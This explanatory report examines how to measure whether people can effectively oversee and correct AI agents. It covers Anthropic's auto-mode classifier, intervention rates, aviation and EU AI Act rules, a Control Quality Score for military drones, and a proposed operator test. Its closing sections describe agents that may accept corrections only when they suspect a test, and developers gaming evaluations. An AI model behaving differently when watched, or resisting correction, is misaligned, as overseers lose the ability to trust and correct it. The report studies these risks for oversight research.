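With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The choice of cases may also make the classifier look better than it is. They came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone later flagged it, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same cases to tune the classifier's first stage.

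That first stage is a quick filter that missed 6.6% of the 52 actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the filter flags, which removes most of the false alarms but also lets more of the dangerous actions through. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests, partly because auto mode doesn't check every file edit.

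Anthropic told users in March that the classifier was no substitute for careful review of important systems, but its August results compare the classifier with ordinary review. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to the testers, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so having them review whatever it let through would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. But these commands were plainly dangerous, whereas the classifier's typical mistake in March was misjudging whether the user had consented.

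Results from real use are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each. If auto mode also led to more false flags, its percentage would be lower even if it didn't reduce harm.

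A good classifier can make an operator safer, but the share of actions it blocks doesn't show what the operator would have noticed or been able to correct.

### Why an intervention rate might fall

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same period, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, as judged by Claude. Anthropic sees this as evidence that agents can handle more autonomy than people give them.

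The agent may have improved. Staff may also have given it easier tasks overall, trusted it more, or paid less attention. Each explanation implies a different pattern in data that the intervention rate leaves out.

| If the main cause is | Seeded faults caught | Work reversed later, on comparable tasks | Outcomes around interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better agent | No change | Less | Runs that nobody interrupts succeed more often |
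| Easier tasks | No change | No change | No change on comparable tasks |
| More trust | Fewer, because users check less | More, unless the skipped checks were unnecessary | Users intervene more again once they learn of a failure |
| Less attention | Fewer, especially late in a session | More | Interruptions come later and prevent less harm |

Several causes can operate at once. Trust and inattention are especially hard to separate because both reduce checking. The clearest difference is that operators' trust should change with news about the agent's reliability, while their attention should recover after a break.

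The choice of tasks can greatly affect how many actions an agent takes per prompt. In Anthropic's study of expertise, the agent took 2.4 times as many actions per prompt for experts as for novices. After the researchers adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step on the five-point expertise scale added 9%. Over four steps that compounds to about 41%, so much of the original difference seems to come from those other factors. The study doesn't establish whether experts supervise better, because the researchers did not observe what happened to the work afterwards and because Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or the reverse.

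There is some direct evidence that agents' output strains people's attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half the work week to read everything their agents produced. Some presumably skip part of it, though they may choose sensibly what to skip.

Product changes can also shift these figures even when the users stay the same. Running Claude Code in a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks it can reach, cut permission prompts by 84%. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode as the default than under the previous default. Approval and interruption rates from before and after that change are therefore not comparable.

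A second measure can help explain why users keep an agent's code. In the programmers' published logs, users kept 65% of what the agent produced in sessions where it wrote almost all the code, compared with 56% in sessions where they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could mean better code or less scrutiny. They also ran a security scanner, which found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the first group of sessions and 0.15 in the second. Better code alone would not explain that difference, so less scrutiny becomes more likely, although the projects may have differed in other ways.

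Researchers could learn more from interruptions by letting an isolated copy of the agent continue after each one. They could then count how many interruptions prevented damage and how many needlessly stopped an agent that would have finished the job without harm. They would also need to review a random sample of uninterrupted runs to find harm that users missed.

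## Combining the measures into one test of effective control

Aviation law requires equipment that pilots can predict and override, and European law will soon require something similar for some AI systems. Neither produces a score, so anyone who wants a single verdict on an AI agent has to decide how to combine the measures.

### How manufacturers comply with the aircraft rule

US rule 25.1302 covers the equipment that the crew of a large airliner use from their seats. The current text, in the eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires the equipment's behaviour to be "predictable and unambiguous" and its design to let the crew "intervene in a manner appropriate to the task". The European version, in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), uses almost the same words.

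The FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013) explains to manufacturers what this means. A trained crew should know how a system will respond to their actions or to changes in the situation well enough to operate it safely. They don't need to know its internal logic. Displays should let them answer three questions: "What is it doing?", "What is it trying to do?" and "What is it going to do next?" Operators of AI agents answer much the same questions in the freeze-and-ask test.

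The requirements on prediction and intervention don't apply to systems that need little or no human interaction, such as engine controllers. This exemption is reasonable for a device with one narrow job, but it would be a bad one to copy for AI agents, because an agent that runs unattended can still do many different things.

Manufacturers can show compliance in five ways:

- a statement that the equipment is similar to something already approved
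- a description of the design
- a calculation or analysis
- an evaluation, in which people try a mock-up or simulator that may differ from the final product
- a test on equipment that matches the final design.

The manufacturer proposes a combination of methods and agrees on it with the regulator. The FAA allows manufacturers to use analysis even to show that crews can intervene, provided they describe the analysis thoroughly. In principle, then, a manufacturer could make that case without observing any crew intervene.

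The regulators' joint guidance is more demanding. CATA, a group of the US, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities, describes a method in which crews fly realistic scenarios containing events likely to provoke errors, such as a system failure, without being told beforehand what will fail. Trained observers record hesitation and odd strategies as well as errors, then interview the crew. Questionnaires alone are not enough, because crews don't notice all their own mistakes. The accepted minimum is three to five crews.

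This method can find design problems, but it doesn't estimate how often crews will fail to intervene, and it has gaps that matter for newer machines. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues point out in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that the rule assumes the aircraft is a tool of the pilot responsible for it. They add that the industry has no settled best practice for checking a safety assessment's assumptions about how crews will respond. Boeing made one such assumption about how quickly pilots would react to MCAS.

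### What Article 14 leaves unmeasured

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state (quoted in Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

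These abilities cover most of the steps from knowing an agent's state to correcting it. But the article doesn't specify how many anomalies overseers have to detect, how quickly, or how to check that they do. Even if a provider supplied clear documentation and a working stop button, its customers could still miss most errors, as the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most silent defects.

Gardhouse and colleagues object that the article assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse its actions. They also argue that organisations using a system don't have to implement the provider's oversight measures. This second claim seems a little too strong. Those organisations must follow the provider's instructions, and Gardhouse and colleagues conclude only that this duty "does not clearly extend" to complex oversight arrangements.

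Many agents will fall outside Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems. A system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A general programming agent would probably not qualify, even if it can delete a company's database.

Article 14 also doesn't apply yet. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the late arrival of technical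 standards for compliance as one reason for the delay.

Those standards could still supply the missing measurements. In aviation, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

### How the formula changes the verdict

Suppose a test finds that operators notice 60% of an agent's faults. When they notice one, they choose the right correction 80% of the time. The agent complies with 90% of those corrections, and 70% of the corrections it complies with take effect in time. These are three ways to combine the rates:

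| Formula | Score | Pass mark of 0.5 | Pass mark of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.30 | Fail | Fail |
| Minimum | 0.60 | Pass | Fail |
| Mean | 0.75 | Pass | Pass |

Only multiplying the success rates of each step gives the share of faults corrected in time. Out of 100 faults, operators notice 60 and choose the right correction for 48. The agent complies in about 43 of those cases, and about 30 corrections arrive in time.

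The mean is the worst of the three because it lets a strong link make up for a broken one. If the agent never complied, operators would stop no faults, but the mean of 0.6, 0.8, 0 and 0.7 would still be 0.53. The minimum would correctly be 0, but it doesn't reflect how many links are weak. Four links at 0.6 have the same minimum as the example, although operators would stop only 13% of faults (0.6⁴ = 0.13).

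The minimum is more useful for deciding what to fix. Raising the lowest score, noticing, from 0.6 to 0.7 would increase the product from 0.30 to 0.35, while raising compliance from 0.9 to 1 would increase it only to 0.34.

Multiplying the rates gives the correct result only if they all come from the same faults. Suppose half of an agent's faults are slow, leaving plenty of time to intervene, and half are fast, leaving very little. Once operators notice a fault, they correct it in time in 90% of slow cases and 10% of fast ones. They notice 60% of all faults, and the two correction rates average 50%, so multiplying gives an estimate of 30% of faults stopped.

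| | Slow faults noticed | Fast faults noticed | Faults actually stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow faults are easier to see | 90% | 30% | 42% |
| Fast faults are easier to see | 30% | 90% | 18% |

Nobody can therefore build a score by multiplying a detection rate from one published study by a compliance rate from another.

Undoing harm gives operators a second chance after the other links have failed, so it doesn't belong in the product. If operators stop 30% of faults and can later repair half of the rest, they avoid permanent harm in 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 65% of cases. Treating repair as a fifth link would give 0.30 × 0.5 = 15%, which wrongly implies that having backups makes control worse.

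### The Control Quality Score

Sahoo, whose framework for military agents includes the Correction Impact Ratio and irreversibility budgets, combines six measures into a Control Quality Score. The proposal dates from March 2026. Each part runs from 0 to 1:

1. Interpretation is how closely the agent's reading of instructions matches what operators meant.
2. Correction is the Correction Impact Ratio divided by a target, up to a maximum of 1.
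3. Belief starts from the largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's on any key assessment. The part is 1 minus that gap as a share of the largest gap allowed.
4. Irreversibility is the share of the irreversibility budget that remains.
5. Freshness is 1 minus the time since the operator last confirmed the agent's state, as a share of the longest time allowed.
6. Coherence is the share of agents in a group that respond to test commands and act consistently with their orders.

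The score is the lowest of the six. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander monitors more closely, and between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, a person must authorise every action, and below 0.2, the agents enter a predefined safe state, such as returning to base. Software outside the agents enforces these restrictions, so the agents can't get around them by arguing.

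Sahoo illustrates the score with the invented drone mission. At minute 28, the commander tells the drones to disregard the enemy's false data, and at minute 33 resets the beliefs of the one that didn't fully comply.

| Minute | Interpretation | Correction | Belief | Irreversibility | Freshness | Coherence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
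| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 45 | not given | not given | not given | not given | not given | not given | 0.86 |

The recovery to 0.86 doesn't follow from the formulas. Irreversibility is a running total, so the remaining share of a fixed budget can never rise. When this share is 0.71, a drone with a budget of 5 has used 1.45. The score can reach 0.86 only if every part is at least 0.86, which would mean the drone had used no more than 0.70. With the original budget, the score could not have risen above 0.71, and the drones would have stayed under closer monitoring.

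The commander might have enlarged or renewed the budget. An appendix lists authorising this among commanders' duties, but the account of the mission doesn't mention it. If that is what happened, the score rose without anyone reversing an action. The score would then show how much more the drones were allowed to do, not how much irreversible action they had already taken.

The correction figures are inconsistent too. At minutes 0 and 33, the ratios of 0.92 and 0.88 appear in the table unchanged, which implies a target of 1. At minute 28, a ratio of 0.4 becomes 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. With a target of 1 throughout, the score at minute 28 would have been 0.40 instead of 0.58, which is on the edge of the level at which a person must authorise everything.

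The minimum score of 0.58 came from belief alone, and would have been the same if every drone had obeyed the correction perfectly. This contradicts Sahoo's further claim that the minimum reflected the "compound effect" of belief and correction getting worse together.

These errors are fixable. The deeper problem with using the minimum here is that several parts of Sahoo's score depend on limits that somebody has to choose, whereas every number in the four-link example is a share of cases. If the operator last confirmed the agent's state 15 minutes ago, freshness is 0.5 with a limit of 30 minutes and 0.75 with a limit of an hour. Changing that limit could change which part is lowest, and therefore what the agents are allowed to do.

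The six parts also leave out much of what the operator contributes, including whether they notice faults and how quickly they respond. An operator who confirms every status report without reading it would still keep freshness high.

Nobody has tried the score on real operators. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibrating, that the system could overload the people using it, and that an enemy could lower the score to make the drones stop working. The score's main advantage is that it would be measured throughout a mission. An agent that accepted corrections in a test before the mission might stop accepting them after hours of misleading data.

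### A test with real operators

A test can avoid most of these problems by measuring how much harm operators prevent and using the rates for each link to explain the failures.

The operators in the test should resemble the people who will use the agent and have the same training. Choosing such operators is difficult even in aviation. *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*, a paper from the aircraft manufacturers' trade association GAMA, notes that existing guidance lacks detailed criteria for choosing representative pilots. Operators should also have other work to do during the test if they would have it in practice.

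Each operator directs the agent through realistic tasks in a copy of a real environment. Most runs contain no planted fault. In the others, the experimenter replays a recorded run up to the first step of a mistake and then lets the live agent continue, so the operator has a real agent to correct. The faults should range from obvious to silent and leave the operator anywhere from seconds to minutes to respond, and a few should affect several agents at once.

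The test also needs a comparison without the override. Just before each fault, the experimenter copies the agent and its environment, and lets the copy continue with nobody able to intervene. Suppose 100 faults lead to permanent harm in 70 of the copies but only 40 of the supervised runs. The operators reduced the number of harmful cases from 70 to 40, or by 43%. They shouldn't get credit for all 60 supervised runs that avoided permanent harm, because 30 of the copies avoided it without any intervention.

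Copies of the fault-free runs are also useful because they show how many tasks would have finished safely if the operator had not stopped them.

How much to expect of operators is a separate choice. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding standards. The first requires the operator only to take over when the AI system fails or reaches its limits. The second also requires the operator to detect the system's errors. The third requires the person and the system together to do better than either alone. The comparison with unsupervised copies is enough to test error detection, but testing the third standard also requires a group of people who do the same tasks without the agent.

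The company or regulator running the test should publish the pass marks before it starts. Otherwise, a company with the results in the four-link example could simply report the mean. These marks are invented, but they show the form:

| What the test counts | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Reduction in permanent harm, compared with the unsupervised copies | At least 80% |
| Fault-free runs that operators stop needlessly | At most 5% |
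| Runs in which the agent starts a new action after the software accepts a stop command | None in 300 |
| Requests in the operator's own words that lead to a serious side effect | At most 2% |

The agent and its controls pass only if they meet every mark. This is as strict as taking the minimum, but it doesn't require putting different quantities on one scale. The second mark prevents operators from passing by stopping everything. It also guards against a problem the FAA describes in cockpits, where crews may find ways around protections that become a nuisance.

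Scores for knowing the agent's state, predicting its behavior and noticing faults don't need their own pass marks. If operators prevent too little harm, those scores will show why.

### How many trials are enough

If the software fails to stop an agent in 1% of cases, it will still pass 300 trials in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). Passing 300 trials without a failure therefore supports a failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, n trials without a failure support a rate below roughly 3/n at the same confidence level, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

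A single failure makes the test considerably longer. Supporting a rate below 1% then takes about 475 trials instead of 300.

By this standard, most published results are weak evidence that failures are rare. In Munirathinam's test, software successfully ended all 120 runs after a stop notice, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.5%. If five airline crews all intervene successfully, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Testing five crews is much better for finding common problems than rare ones. A design flaw that affects one crew in three has an 87% chance of appearing at least once, while a flaw that affects one crew in 20 has a 23% chance.

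Repeated trials with the same people also provide less information than the same number of independent trials, because each person tends to succeed or fail repeatedly. Suppose 30 operators face ten faults each, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.2. A standard correction divides the 300 trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, giving the equivalent of about 107 independent trials. If there were no failures, the results would then support a failure rate below about 2.8%.

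Keeping faults realistically rare makes the test more expensive. If one run in 20 contains a fault, 300 faults require 6,000 runs, which take 1,000 hours of operators' time at ten minutes each. Making faults more common would save money, but operators would probably watch more closely than they do in ordinary work.

Experimenters can test some links without people. Software can issue thousands of stop commands overnight and send the same typed correction to many copies of an agent. Operators' time can then go to measuring what depends on people, such as whether they notice a fault. Those results will still have wide margins of error, so a pass mark should apply to the unfavourable end of the margin, not the average.

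### Air traffic control agents under a regulated assessment

A trial in British air traffic control tested AI agents against an existing professional standard. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, adapted the first course that trainee controllers take at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. The course follows the UK regulator's requirements.

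The assessment covered two agents, Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon, which searches for the best set of flight paths. Each directed simulated aircraft through three 30-minute exercises that the developers had kept hidden from it. Instructors graded each agent's safety, controlling, planning and coordination with other sectors, and wrote down their reasons. A separate assessor then decided whether each skill was satisfactory. An agent had to be satisfactory in all four to pass.

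Neither Falcon nor Hawk did. In January 2025, Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, and Hawk was not satisfactory in anything. Hawk's developers then revised it, and in August it was satisfactory in everything except safety.

Both agents failed on safety, although no aircraft came too close to another. Controllers must give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the weather changed or a pilot responded late, and the agents didn't always do this. They would have passed a test that counted only collisions or near misses. Tests of operators' control could likewise record cases where an agent avoided harm only by luck.

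The grading relied on judgement, so Carvell and colleagues checked whether instructors agreed. At least seven instructors graded each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. Carvell and colleagues call this strong agreement, but a borderline agent could still pass with one instructor and fail with another. Instructors agreed about as much when grading agents as when grading trainees.

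The trial measured how well an agent does a controller's job, but it did not test effective control, because no operator tried to predict, redirect or stop the agent. An agent could pass the whole course and still ignore a supervisor. Three exercises are also far too few to show that serious mistakes are rare.

### How the test could mislead

Any published test gives companies a reason to improve the score instead of the control it measures. A company might train its agent on the known faults, or add an alert that recognises little else. Hidden exercises help only until they are first used. Hawk's developers revised it in response to the assessor's comments, and its second assessment seems to have used the same three exercises. Its better grades may therefore partly reflect practice on those exercises. A regulator could reduce this problem by writing new faults for every test.

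Operators can also learn the test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed more silent defects after they had seen their results, and at least one had begun to expect traps. Professional testers who take part every month would learn even faster. CATA deals with a related problem by telling pilots who work for the manufacturer to behave like ordinary airline pilots, but people probably can't set aside what they know when told to. Recruiting new operators for each test is safer. Evaluators should also report results from each person's first session separately, since they are closest to what a new user would achieve.

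A result applies only to the version tested. A new model, a changed default or an extra tool can alter any link. Repeating the whole test after every update would be impractical for products that change every few weeks. Aviation's statement of similarity offers a shortcut, but the FAA warns that two features approved on separate aircraft may be incompatible on the same flight deck. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat the automated trials after every update, and the trials with people whenever the automated results shift or the controls change.

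The hardest problem is that an agent may behave differently because it suspects a test. Models sometimes say they suspect one, though this doesn't prove that they act differently. But if an agent accepts corrections more readily when it suspects a test, the measured compliance rate will be too high.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested threatens some measures much more than others. Whether an operator notices a planted fault depends mostly on the operator and the display, so the agent's suspicions should matter less there. Compliance with typed corrections is the most affected, because it depends on what the model chooses to do. Experimenters could build test tasks from records of real work and compare the results with how the agent responds to corrections in everyday use. Stop controls that act on the surrounding software are the least affected, since they end the run whether or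 not the model suspects anything.
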